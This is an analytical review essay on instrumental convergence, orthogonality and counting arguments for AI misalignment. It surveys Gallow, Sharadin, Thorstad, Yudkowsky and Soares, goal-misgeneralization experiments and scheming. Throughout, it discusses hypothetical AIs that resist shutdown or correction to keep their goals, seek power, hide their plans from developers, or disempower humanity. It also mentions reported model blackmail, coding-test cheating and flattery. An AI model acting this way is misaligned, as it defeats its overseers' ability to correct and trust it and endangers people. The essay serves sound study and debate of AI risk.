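- We expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well, to a degree he calls μ.
- A world is as likely to score a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
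- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

For some results he also assumes that every world's score comes from the same normal distribution (the bell curve). He calls a means convergent if the agent has more than a 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. This threshold is low, since with ten options, a means that the agent has an 11% chance of choosing would count as convergent.

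Goals that give no reason to seek power are easy to think of. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would keep you waiting if it stopped to improve itself or hoard resources. Gallow doesn't rest his case on such examples, because the instrumental convergence thesis is about what is likely.

### One-off decisions

In a single decision between any two acts A and B, an agent with randomly sampled desires is as likely to prefer A to B as the reverse. If an agent's desires favour A, flipping every world's score around μ, so that a world 3 points above μ is now 3 points below it, produces desires that favour B by the same margin. Under Gallow's conditions, the flipped desires are just as likely as the originals.

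With three or more acts, the chances can differ because some acts have more predictable results. If scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of our estimate of EU(A) is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities P(W | A). That square root is 1 for an act certain to produce one world. For an act that might produce any of four worlds with equal probability, it is √(4 × (1/4)²) = 1/2, because worlds the agent likes and worlds it dislikes partly cancel out. An act with a wider spread is more likely to come out best or worst. Given one certain act and two of these four-world acts, an agent has about a 40% chance of choosing the certain one and about a 30% chance of choosing each of the others.

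There is a limited bias towards acts that leave less to chance. To be best, an act has to beat every rival, and it has a 50% chance of beating any particular one, so no act in a one-off decision can have more than a 50% chance of being best. Gallow also proves a minimum chance of 1/2^(n − 1) when there are n acts, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. The minimum assumes that the agent can care about which act it performs as well as about the results. He thinks this is realistic, since an agent that loves calculating pi might not want to take time off to turn people into raw materials.

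A bias towards leaving less to chance has no obvious connection to most of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. If anything, an agent that improves its own intelligence leaves more to chance, because it can't yet tell what it will choose once it is smarter. A reader of Gallow's 2023 online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, suggested that the bias would favour getting rid of other agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Gallow replied that a plan to kill everyone depends on how people respond, so it might leave more to chance than the alternatives.

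### Sequences of choices

Resources are mostly useful later, so a series of choices is a better test than a single choice. Gallow considers two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want at each later point and chooses its first act accordingly.

In one of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes there are ten plans, only one of which is to take the first prize, so a resolute agent has a 90% chance of waiting. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, so it also has a 90% chance of waiting. Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues that random goals favour keeping options open.

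Gallow finds a similar bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can pick the better of two possible worlds, but if it changes them, it gets a third. If the scores it gives the three worlds all come from the same distribution, it has a two-thirds chance of keeping its desires. This confirms one item on Bostrom's list, at least in simple cases, and Gallow accepts that such an agent may not let people shut it down in order to change what it wants.

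He doesn't find a general bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. When the game can go on for many rounds, most plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play. So a bias towards choices that could lead to more choices is not a bias towards staying alive.

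The example is correct, but it depends on a safe option that leaves the agent with no further choices. Usually an agent that stays alive has more choices ahead of it than one that dies, and the same bias then favours survival. Gallow calls the thesis "mostly false" because, for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not. But Bostrom's claim was about a wide range of situations, so a few exceptions can't refute it. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an AI might face, so he can't say how common the exceptions are.

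His conclusion about catastrophe is more secure. Even if random desires make an agent somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it may be very unlikely to do either. A person picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

### The missing actions

One commenter on the 2023 draft complained that its models contain no actions like gaining resources or improving technology. The commenter proposed a world of 1,000 numbers that lasts a million steps. The agent can make small changes to the numbers, or it can improve its technology first and make larger changes later. The commenter thought it clear that the vast majority of random goals would favour getting more control early.

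Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove results about every decision, not about one model. For any two plans, a resolute agent is just as likely to prefer one as the other. He saw two opposing biases in the commenter's example, and had no idea which would be stronger, because improving technology might open up more plans but might also make their results less predictable.

The commenter answered that comparing two plans at a time misses the point. If an agent has 1,000 plans and 900 of them begin with improving technology, it can be equally likely to choose each plan and still have a 90% chance of improving its technology. The commenter is right about this, and the example of the ten prizes works the same way. So the result about pairs of plans can't show that agents with random desires won't usually seek resources. Gallow's finished paper keeps this result and still doesn't include the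 kind of action the commenter wanted.

But the commenter's example also has a problem, because under Gallow's conditions its agent is no more likely to start by improving its technology than by making any particular small change. To rule out the two biases, the commenter made everything in the example predictable and gave the agent the same number of actions with or without better technology. Every complete history is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and equally many histories begin with each action.

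Better technology does have an advantage if the agent values similar outcomes similarly. Suppose an agent at position 0 on a line decides whether to upgrade and then moves left or right twice. Without the upgrade, each move covers 1 unit, so it can finish at −2, 0 or 2. With the upgrade, each move covers 10 units, so it can finish at −20, 0 or 20. If the agent cares only about its final position, and the values it gives to different positions are independent, it is equally likely to prefer either set. But suppose positions within a few units of each other are worth nearly the same, while the values of distant ones are independent. Then all the positions it can reach without the upgrade are worth about as much as position 0. With the upgrade, it can choose the best of three positions with independent values, and about two thirds of the time that position will be clearly better than any it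 could reach without the upgrade.

Another commenter objected to the independence condition because we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. This seems right for most goals people would give an AI or even think of. So "random goals" is as ambiguous as Bertrand's random chord, since one way of sampling goals makes better technology a convergent means and the other doesn't. The same commenter thought the only non-arbitrary probabilities for goals are those that actual training produces. Gallow grants random goals for the sake of argument, but his results still depend on what "random" means.

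### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges the claim that more resources would help with almost any goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals, so the claim depends on what "promotes" means. Sharadin argues that neither of the main philosophical accounts of promotion supports Bostrom's conclusion.

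On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but it is hard to decide what to compare the action with. Comparing it with doing nothing fails if, for example, a university will hire an applicant only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, although it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Comparing the action with not doing it fails in a different case. Suppose the applicant will get the job if he emails either the head of department or the dean, and he would email one if he didn't email the other. By this test neither email promotes his goal, although each guarantees success.

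Sharadin favours a contrastive version, on which an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some specific alternative. "Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal" is then an incomplete claim, and he considers two ways to complete it:

- *Extreme resources rather than none.* This is plausible for almost any goal, but it is dangerous only if the agent has no other choice. We could prevent that by making moderate resources easy to get, for example through a basic income that includes AIs.
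- *Extreme resources rather than moderate ones.* This would be dangerous, but it is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

He compares the argument to a warning that a man called Brett has reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals. The warning sounds alarming because it leaves out the alternative, which was to cook and eat poison.

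This is a good objection to the slogan that more resources are always better. It doesn't depend much on the contrastive account, though, because anyone who uses expected utility already has to compare an option with all the alternatives.

The other account says that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Sharadin points out that having more resources doesn't bring the world closer to matching a goal, such as counting every grain of sand, unless resources are part of the goal. But by this standard, buying an umbrella on a sunny day doesn't promote the goal of staying dry tomorrow. An account that leaves out preparation is too narrow to test claims about means. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with an account based on probability, which brings back the question of what to compare.

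His objection is weakest against open-ended goals such as calculating digits of pi. He replies that nobody has shown most goals are like this. He also argues that extreme resources could be useful to have even though trying to get them is a mistake, because the attempt is harder and could fail disastrously. Whether it is a mistake depends on how the agent values success. Suppose a modest plan has a 95% chance of producing 100 units of what the agent wants, while a bid for total control has a 10% chance of producing 10,000 units and otherwise produces none. The expected amounts are 95 and 1,000 units. An agent that values every unit equally will try for total control, while one that wants only 100 units will not.

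### From some power to catastrophic power

Thorstad points to a gap at the end of the argument. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, or it might pursue some power but not enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AIs would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

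Even a theorem that covers agents that care about people leaves this gap. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) describe an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe. Suppose the agent values the best state of our region over the worst by at most c. It will still take our resources if it can gain more than c by using them elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and the theorem doesn't determine how large c will be. If designers make the agent care enough about our region, it will move resources into the region instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares worry that even then it might rearrange the region in ways that people don't want, but that depends on what it values there.

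The theorems of Turner and colleagues are even further from a conclusion about catastrophe. In these theorems, power means the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent can seek that kind of power to help people or save whales. Thorstad calls it premise shifting to argue from results about keeping options open or resisting shutdown to a conclusion about disempowering humanity.

He raises four more challenges. Many theorems make few assumptions about designers, who will try to avoid dangerous goals. Some of the threats have simple technical fixes. The AIs in the models are wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons not to. They also have little moral understanding or motivation. The challenges about foolishness and morality show that an argument is missing, but they don't show that AIs will be safe. An AI could understand why people object to losing control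 and not care. Orthogonality allows this, but how likely it is depends on training.

Thorstad illustrates a possible simple fix, which he calls Dreamland. Instead of shutting an agent down, we offer it a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that it can move between but never leave. Suppose we replace shutdown in the earlier four-outcome example with ten dreams, leaving three outcomes outside. If we rank all 13 outcomes in every possible way, a dream comes first in 10/13 of the rankings, or about 77%. By the theorems' reasoning, most goals now favour Dreamland. Defenders who accept this also accept an easy way to make most agents harmless. They could instead say that an intelligent agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, but then they can no longer argue from the number of states alone.

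An intelligent agent probably would see this, but defenders can reply that if all ten dreams are worth the same as shutdown, they amount to a single option, and one of the three outside outcomes again comes first in three quarters of the rankings. As with the upgrade on the line, an agent that gives similar outcomes similar values gains more from having varied options than from having many. But this restores only a claim about most rankings, and we still need a reason to expect the AI's own ranking to be typical.

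Thorstad (2026) develops this last point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He reduces the list to three challenges. He keeps premise shifting and simple fixes, and adds that we can learn little from facts about relabelled goals about how an agent with its own goals will behave. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, a crime gets the highest value. But he isn't lucky to prefer helping, and he wouldn't become more dangerous if we thought of more crimes. Unlike his other challenges, this one is an objection to counting, because he denies that the relabelled goals were ever likely.

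The 2026 paper drops the discussion of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and adds a reply to a less formal argument, that developers will deploy misaligned AIs and that misaligned AIs will seek catastrophic power. Thorstad answers that some misalignment is unsurprising but may be harmless, as with an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. To be dangerous, a misaligned AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or have another goal that could outweigh that concern. The second possibility is hard to rule out for open-ended goals. If an AI values each new digit of pi at 1 and human disempowerment at minus one billion, it will still accept disempowerment in exchange for more than a billion extra digits.

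Thorstad doubts that advanced AIs will be misaligned to this degree, because language models already understand morality fairly well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that GPT-4o can identify the right answer, but a schemer would give the same answer. Thorstad also notes that an AI planning to disempower people would have reason to hide its plan.

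*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which is more favourable to convergence, argued that its predictions are most reliable when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. This is compatible with Thorstad's point, because although absolute power would help with almost any goal, an agent that cared enough about leaving people in control would still refuse it.

### Convergence with and without counting

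Gallow mainly attacks the step from what would be useful to what an agent will pursue. Sharadin attacks the claim about usefulness, and Thorstad attacks the step from pursuing power to causing a catastrophe. All three could be right even if counting goals were a sound way to assign probabilities. Suppose a developer draws an AI's goal from a list of a million small errands, giving each the same chance. We could then count goals without appealing to the principle of indifference, because we would know the goal was chosen this way, but most of the goals would give the AI little reason to seek power.

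Instrumental convergence could also survive if counting arguments were unsound. Suppose a developer successfully trains an AI to maximise a company's profits over the next fifty years. The developer chose this goal, so it doesn't matter what share of possible goals resemble it. The AI would still have reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off, as the goal-by-goal reading implies. Gallow's results about random desires don't apply to this AI, and it has little in common with someone buying gum. But Thorstad's question remains, because whether the AI would overthrow a government to raise profits depends on what else it cares about.

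## The dispute over "many ways to perform well in training", 2025–2026

A developer who trains an AI to maximise profits might get an AI with a different goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the same would happen with any goal. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they write that nobody will be able to predict a mature AI's complicated preferences, and that these are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", whatever the training method. This is a claim about probability, so the possibility reading of orthogonality can't support it.

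*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sums up the book's core argument roughly as follows:

1. Anything like current techniques will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such an AI most wants is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind will be in a position to get the world it wants.

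The dispute over counting concerns the first step. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI would pursue anything except what its developers trained it to pursue: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." For example, an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely a mixture of these. Any of these preferences could lead it to paint the barn, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI is much smarter.

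Yudkowsky and Soares's main comparison is with evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce without making them want as many descendants as possible. In an online poll, they asked whether people would pay a dollar to have a million children around the world each carry one of their chromosomes. Since a person has 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 children. Nearly half of more than 1,500 respondents said no. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

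We can read "many ways" as a warning that good behaviour in training doesn't tell us what an AI wants. That warning is sound even if there are only two ways to perform well. We can also read the phrase as a forecast that an AI will probably want the wrong thing because most of the ways to perform well involve wrong goals. To justify the book's phrase "vanishingly unlikely", we need a claim as strong as the forecast. But the forecast is very close to the hazy argument for overfitting that Belrose and Pope had used as a parody.

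Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote a passage where Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to a counting argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "most possible goals" related to friendly role-playing would not produce good or even survivable results if an AI pursued them hard. Barnett and his co-authors reply that most possible motives for bringing cookies to the office aren't generous either, but nobody suspects a colleague of poisoning the cookies unless there is specific evidence. We trust colleagues because we know a lot about people, and we know less about the motives of AIs. But the example shows that the number of possible motives is a poor reason for suspicion.

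They also point out that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien drives, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitism, is distinctly human. This counts against the idea that training picks preferences at random from a vast space, but a superintelligence with human vices could still do a great deal of harm.

### Reasons that don't depend on a count

Yudkowsky and Soares do say more about how training goes wrong in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also on the book's website, where they use the example of squirrels hoarding nuts. A squirrel could in principle plan for winter in order to pass on its genes, but that would take a sophisticated brain, and its ancestors had to survive the winter before they had one. An urge to hoard was easier to evolve. They argue that gradient descent likewise selects whatever mechanism most easily makes behaviour more useful,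 even if this builds in a drive nobody intended.

They add that the training data for language models fits "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well. They think current models have learned something closer to the second, which would explain why some flatter users even when flattery feeds a delusion.

This is a better argument than "many ways", and it doesn't need the principle of indifference. If gradient descent takes the easiest drive that works, the number of harder ones hardly matters. But the argument implies that an AI's preferences are less mysterious than the book suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares say that theory had predicted for decades that AIs would learn to seek approval instead of what is good for people. If so, at least some unintended drives are predictable, and developers can look for them.

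Barnett and colleagues object to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change an animal's motives only through its genes, which contain none of what the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel. If everyone around a child considers it immoral to lend money at interest, the child will very probably grow up to agree. Their objection weakens the inference from evolution to AI, but finer control over parameters doesn't by itself determine which of two goals a network learns when both fit the data equally well.

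### The agent that ran past the coin

The book also revived discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the AI Optimists post, a reviewer cited the website's answer about "many ways" as a current example of the reasoning that Belrose and Pope had criticised. The reviewer asked why that reasoning doesn't also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and every other successful use of deep learning. Chat assistants even follow instructions in other languages when their instruction training was in English. The reviewer thought that people who want to stop the development of superintelligence should use arguments that don't prove too much, but was not claiming that alignment is easy.

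The reviewer's main example was the agent that learned to run to the end of a CoinRun level instead of collecting the coin. The reviewer said that randomising the coin's position in "just a couple percent" of training episodes fixed the problem.

The experiment is from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. To test how consistently agents learned the wrong goal, they trained more agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares improved them further. The reviewer's number is therefore about right, but "fixed" is too strong.

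The result is still impressive, because 2% creates only a weak incentive. If we ignore deaths, an agent that always runs to the end averages 98% × 10 = 9.8 points per level even if it never touches a randomly placed coin, while an agent that gets every coin averages 10. A difference of at most 0.2 points was enough to change what the agents pursued. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level later found coins anywhere in the level.

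As the reviewer noted, we couldn't have taken this result for granted. A vast number of strange policies also fit the training levels. For example, an agent could fetch the coin in exactly the levels where it had seen a misplaced one and run to the end in all the others. Under the forecasting version of "many ways", we should have expected a policy like that, but the agents learned to look for coins.

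But a few percent isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually made the region larger. To their surprise, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese during training.

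The wrong goals in these experiments were also far from arbitrary. An agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half. The misdirected behaviour was consistent when Langosco and colleagues repeated training from different random starts. They expect unintended goals to be easier to learn than the intended goal or to bring rewards more often along the way. So the experiments give Yudkowsky and Soares real examples of AIs learning the wrong goal, but they don't support the idea that this happens because there are so many wrong goals.

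To correct such an agent, developers have to train it in situations where the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these "distinguishing levels". Its results suggest that agents which did badly on these levels still had the skills to pursue the wrong goal. Developers can only add such levels if they know or can guess which goals to tell apart. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay had similarly pointed out that when a network generalises badly, people work out what their data was missing and collect more. Deep learning's success is therefore partly due to such repairs, which is encouraging for faults that developers can see but not for a fault that an AI has reason to hide.

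### Counting with weights

Another commenter told the reviewer that a counting argument need not treat all goals as equally likely. The commenter suggested weighting goals, or the processes that generate them, by complexity or, better still, by what we know about the biases of deep learning. "Now you have a counting argument," the commenter wrote. Under every reasonable weighting the commenter could think of, solutions that generalise in unwanted ways vastly outweigh those that generalise as intended.

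The reviewer asked what the counting still added to the argument. Almost every lottery ticket loses, so ours will probably lose, because all tickets have the same chance. Suppose instead that a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every guess at its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that its chance of heads is between about 0.57 and 0.63. Counting the wrong guesses doesn't help when some guesses are much more probable than others. The commenter answered that we multiply the number of possibilities by their probabilities, and that any such argument needs a measure.

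That answer is correct, and it makes part of the disagreement a matter of terminology. But an argument that includes weights needs evidence that they favour unwanted goals, and the commenter only said that they do. The coin agents are a problem for any general version of the claim, because if unwanted solutions outweighed intended ones under every reasonable weighting, it would be odd for 2% of the levels to make so much difference. A defender could say that looking for coins is simple, whereas what people want from a superintelligence is complicated. That may be true, but then the argument depends on the complexity of human wishes, and having many ways to do well in training adds little to it.

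In another comment, Steven Byrnes says that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". We could count goals by listing "The goal is AARDVARK", "The goal is ABACUS" and so on, which makes a much longer list than "The goal is HELPFULNESS" alone. We could also compare simplicity, since "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". A program that stops after "is" will read whatever junk comes next in memory and use it as its goal.

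At eight bits per letter, random bits would spell "helpfulness" once in 2^88 tries, and halving a program's weight for each additional bit gives the same ratio. Byrnes concludes, as Hubinger did in 2024, that the overfitting parody does not apply to either method.

The equivalence holds for Byrnes's example, but the example assumes that an AI has a blank space for a goal and that something random fills it. Belrose and Pope rejected this "goal slot". A network's parameters start out random, but training then changes any that affect its performance. Byrnes's picture therefore applies only if the goal makes no difference to performance, so that training can't correct it. He thinks this is true of an AI that can scheme.

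### Assuming that the AI can scheme

The reviewer had suggested that deception is more complicated than honesty because it takes long-term planning. Byrnes agrees that this makes capable deceivers rare among all possible networks. Networks with random parameters can't deceive anyone effectively, GPT-2 couldn't either, and he says even GPT-5 has some limitations. But an argument about powerful AI starts from the assumption that training has already produced these abilities, so it no longer matters how unlikely they were beforehand.

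Some invented figures show how much this can change. Suppose the machinery for long-term planning takes 50 bits to specify, a schemer's goal takes 10 and an honest AI's goal takes 30.

- If only the schemer needs the machinery, it takes 60 bits and the honest AI takes 30. Halving the weight for each bit favours the honest AI by 2^30, or about a billion to one.
- If the AI's job requires long-term planning anyway, both need the machinery. The schemer still takes 60 bits, but the honest AI now takes 80, so the weighting favours the schemer by 2^20, or about a million to one.
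- If the AI has also learned from human writing what its developers want, it might take only 5 bits to make that its goal. The honest AI then takes 55 bits, and the weighting favours it by 32 to one.

So Byrnes is right that we have to make this assumption and that it can reverse the result. But the assumption only lets us ignore how hard the ability is to acquire. We still need to know how hard each goal is to specify in a network that already understands a great deal, which is a question about trained networks that neither side has answered.

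Having an ability is also different from using it. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver must track both the truth and its cover story. Under a weighting that penalises running time as well as length, this would count against schemers. He thinks this evidence might be "infinitesimal", but he doesn't estimate it. The reviewer replied that the earlier comments were implicitly based on such a penalty. In light of Byrnes's comment, the reviewer also lowered a "very grudging" +9 rating of the essay to +1.

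The same assumption limits what we can learn from the coin game. In Byrnes's view, a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so adding more varied levels wouldn't expose it. The coin agent was nowhere near capable of this. Byrnes does concede to Belrose and Pope that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence for catastrophe if we had other reasons to rule out scheming towards misaligned goals.

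### Gyges on the space of minds

In *Counting Arguments and AI* (spring 2026), SE Gyges claims that counting has always been the core of MIRI's position. Gyges compares it to the creationist argument that evolution couldn't have found a working protein because, by creationists' calculations, one is too rare to arise by chance. But evolution keeps the mutations that work, and things that work tend to resemble one another. The proteins we use to see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. Gyges argues that developers likewise start from human data and existing AI systems, so the number of conceivable minds they could never reach is irrelevant.

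This is a good reply to anyone who treats making an AI as a draw from all possible minds. The parallel with proteins is less exact for an AI that can hide its goal. Selection can remove a protein that doesn't work because it harms the organism. Training removes bad behaviour, but an AI that behaves well for the wrong reason gets the same reward as one that behaves well for the right reason.

To show that Yudkowsky has random draws in mind, Gyges quotes three of his earlier texts:

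- In 2008, Yudkowsky considered all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about every such mind has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, he wrote, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has just as many chances to be true.
- In 2013, he wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing that we consider worthwhile.
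- The LessWrong page on orthogonality repeats the first argument with a million bits. It also says that the size of the space undermines the sense that AIs "will" want some particular thing.

The first and third passages are about which minds are possible. Gyges acknowledges that the 2008 text doesn't explicitly tell us to worry about random draws. The LessWrong page warns against assuming that AIs will have a particular alien set of desires, which suggests that it isn't a forecast of what they will want.

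Gyges treats the 2013 sentence as conclusive, but it is a conditional. It describes what would happen if a superintelligence had a random goal, and it would be true even if every developer chose goals with great care. In Gyges's quotation, only an ellipsis separates this sentence from a statement of the orthogonality thesis, so it looks more like a conclusion from the size of the space than it would alone. Yudkowsky may bring up random goals to show that good values won't turn up by accident, so somebody has to put them there. He could believe that without thinking that developers choose goals at random.

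None of the three passages asserts random sampling, although a reader could easily think they do. "Vanishingly unlikely" in the 2025 book is a claim about probability. Gyges calls the phrase a term of art that only makes sense as a comparison between the sizes of two spaces. This reads too much into it, since people also use it to mean "extremely improbable", and Yudkowsky and Soares give other reasons on their website. The end of the sentence, where they say their conclusion holds "no matter how" developers train the AI, is harder to defend. Facts about gradient descent can't establish this for every possible training method, whereas a count of possible preferences would at least apply to all of them.

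Gyges finds another counting argument in the book's claim that an AI would not keep people as they are, even if it had some use for them. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "We would not be its favorite things, among all things it could create." The number of possibilities matters here because a powerful AI could search through them. Suppose it could create a million kinds of thing and valued each independently, with no special regard for people. If each kind, including people, is equally likely to be its favorite, the chance that people are is about one in a million. But this assumes that training gave the AI no special regard for people, which is the point in dispute.

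The essay also notes an inconsistency in how MIRI uses the two older theses. Instrumental convergence holds that capable minds are alike in seeking power, which requires the space of minds to have some structure. Gyges complains that MIRI accepts this structure but ignores any that might help people reach a good outcome. The charge works against the argument from size, because if each claim about all minds has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, so does the claim that all capable minds seek power.

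But instrumental convergence is about what follows from having a goal, while Gyges needs a different kind of structure, concerning which goals training tends to produce. Someone can consistently believe that most goals give reasons to seek power without knowing which goals SGD favours. Gyges's concession therefore doesn't undermine the goal-by-goal reading of instrumental convergence, and it doesn't show that safe goals are easy to reach. Gyges concludes only that catastrophe isn't inevitable and that careless developers could still cause one.

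### Who holds the likelihood reading

Gyges accuses Yudkowsky and his readers of a motte and bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged and relying on a bolder one the rest of the time. In a related 2026 discussion, a commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* insisted that even the strong form of orthogonality is not a claim about which goals are likely to arise when people grow minds in competitive environments. The commenter called the idea that every goal is equally likely to arise this way "trivially false", and took the thesis to be about what somebody with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch.

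Another participant criticised a different use of the thesis, saying that when someone suggests an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal rather than something random like paperclips, people reply "but orthogonality thesis!" as if this settled the matter. A third found it plausible that people do this but hadn't seen it happen, and suggested collecting examples and calling the bolder claim "empirical orthogonality", which seems like good advice. None of the three defended the likelihood reading, so they disagreed mainly about how often other people rely on it.

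The first commenter's interpretation also means that the book needs a separate argument about what AIs will want. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that developers grow AIs rather than craft them. If strong orthogonality is about crafted minds, we can't use it to predict what a grown mind will want.

### Whether every reasonable count agrees

In May 2026, a post on LessWrong used Bertrand's paradox to argue that we can't speak of a "random" AI without knowing how it comes about. The post likened counting goals to comparing land areas on a map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator projection, and misaligned goals may likewise look more or less numerous depending on how we represent minds.

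A commenter answered that this "just kicks the problem one level up". The commenter argued that there are many ways to set up the space of possible minds, but minds that value human happiness take up a large share in almost none of them. Among all possible parameter settings of a gigantic language model, for example, some would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. To make friendliness likely, we would have to add a lot of very specific information to the distribution.

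The post's author called the first part of this "a counting argument about counting arguments", and the objection is fair. Claiming that almost all ways of setting up the space agree requires a measure over those ways, which raises Bertrand's problem again. Forecasts based on the power-seeking theorems have the same problem.

The commenter also imagined picking a goal at random, with shorter descriptions weighted more heavily. This is the best-developed alternative to plain indifference, and it avoids the overfitting parody. But the length of a description depends on the language. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, because we can always include a translator, but a difference of just 100 bits changes the odds by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. "Maximise blackness" may be far shorter than any description of kindness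 in an ordinary programming language, while the two may be about equally short in the concepts of a network that has read a large part of the internet.

Choosing a language therefore plays the same role as choosing how to draw Bertrand's chord. Weighting goals by simplicity applies the principle of indifference to the bits of some language instead of to the goals themselves, so we need a reason to pick that language. The only good reason would be that its short descriptions match what SGD learns easily. Mingard and his colleagues tested this for simple image classifiers, but nobody has tested it for the goals of a capable AI.

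The post's author answered the point about specific information with an example from biology. The author supposed that, of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. We don't know how hard it is to set one up that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still thought that counting arguments provide some evidence, but that they provide less the further they are from how training works.

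The commenter agreed that almost all the work lies in finding out how training changes the odds, and made up some figures to illustrate this. They began with odds of 1 in 10^9999 that a superintelligent network with random parameters is friendly, then guessed that training on human text raises this to about 20% and that later training might raise it to 50%. Odds of 1 in 10^9999 correspond to about 33,000 bits of information, or roughly four kilobytes, which is less than a few pages of plain text. Training data contains vastly more than that, so a shortage of information is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the information has to distinguish an AI that wants what its developers want from one that only behaves as if it did. If the two behave identically throughout training, more examples of good behaviour won't separate them.

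## What tests of trained models show about instrumental goals

Researchers could test the overfitting parody's prediction on real networks, and it was false. Instrumental convergence can now be tested too, because developers can give a language model a goal in plain words, let it use real software, and see whether it tries to gain resources or avoid being switched off.

If models pursued the same means under many different assigned goals without being told to, that would be good evidence for instrumental convergence. The tests would also need a control in which the means doesn't help achieve the goal. If a model resists shutdown just as often when shutdown wouldn't interfere with its goal, it isn't resisting for the sake of the goal.

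The behaviour has three main possible explanations. A model may reason that some means would help with the goal in its instructions. Training may have rewarded similar behaviour, such as getting round obstacles to finish a task, and left the model with a habit. Or the model may imitate text, since people have written many stories about AIs that fight to survive. These explanations can overlap (a model may have learned to reason about means because training rewarded it), but they imply different conditions under which the behaviour should stop.

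### Shutdown in the middle of a task

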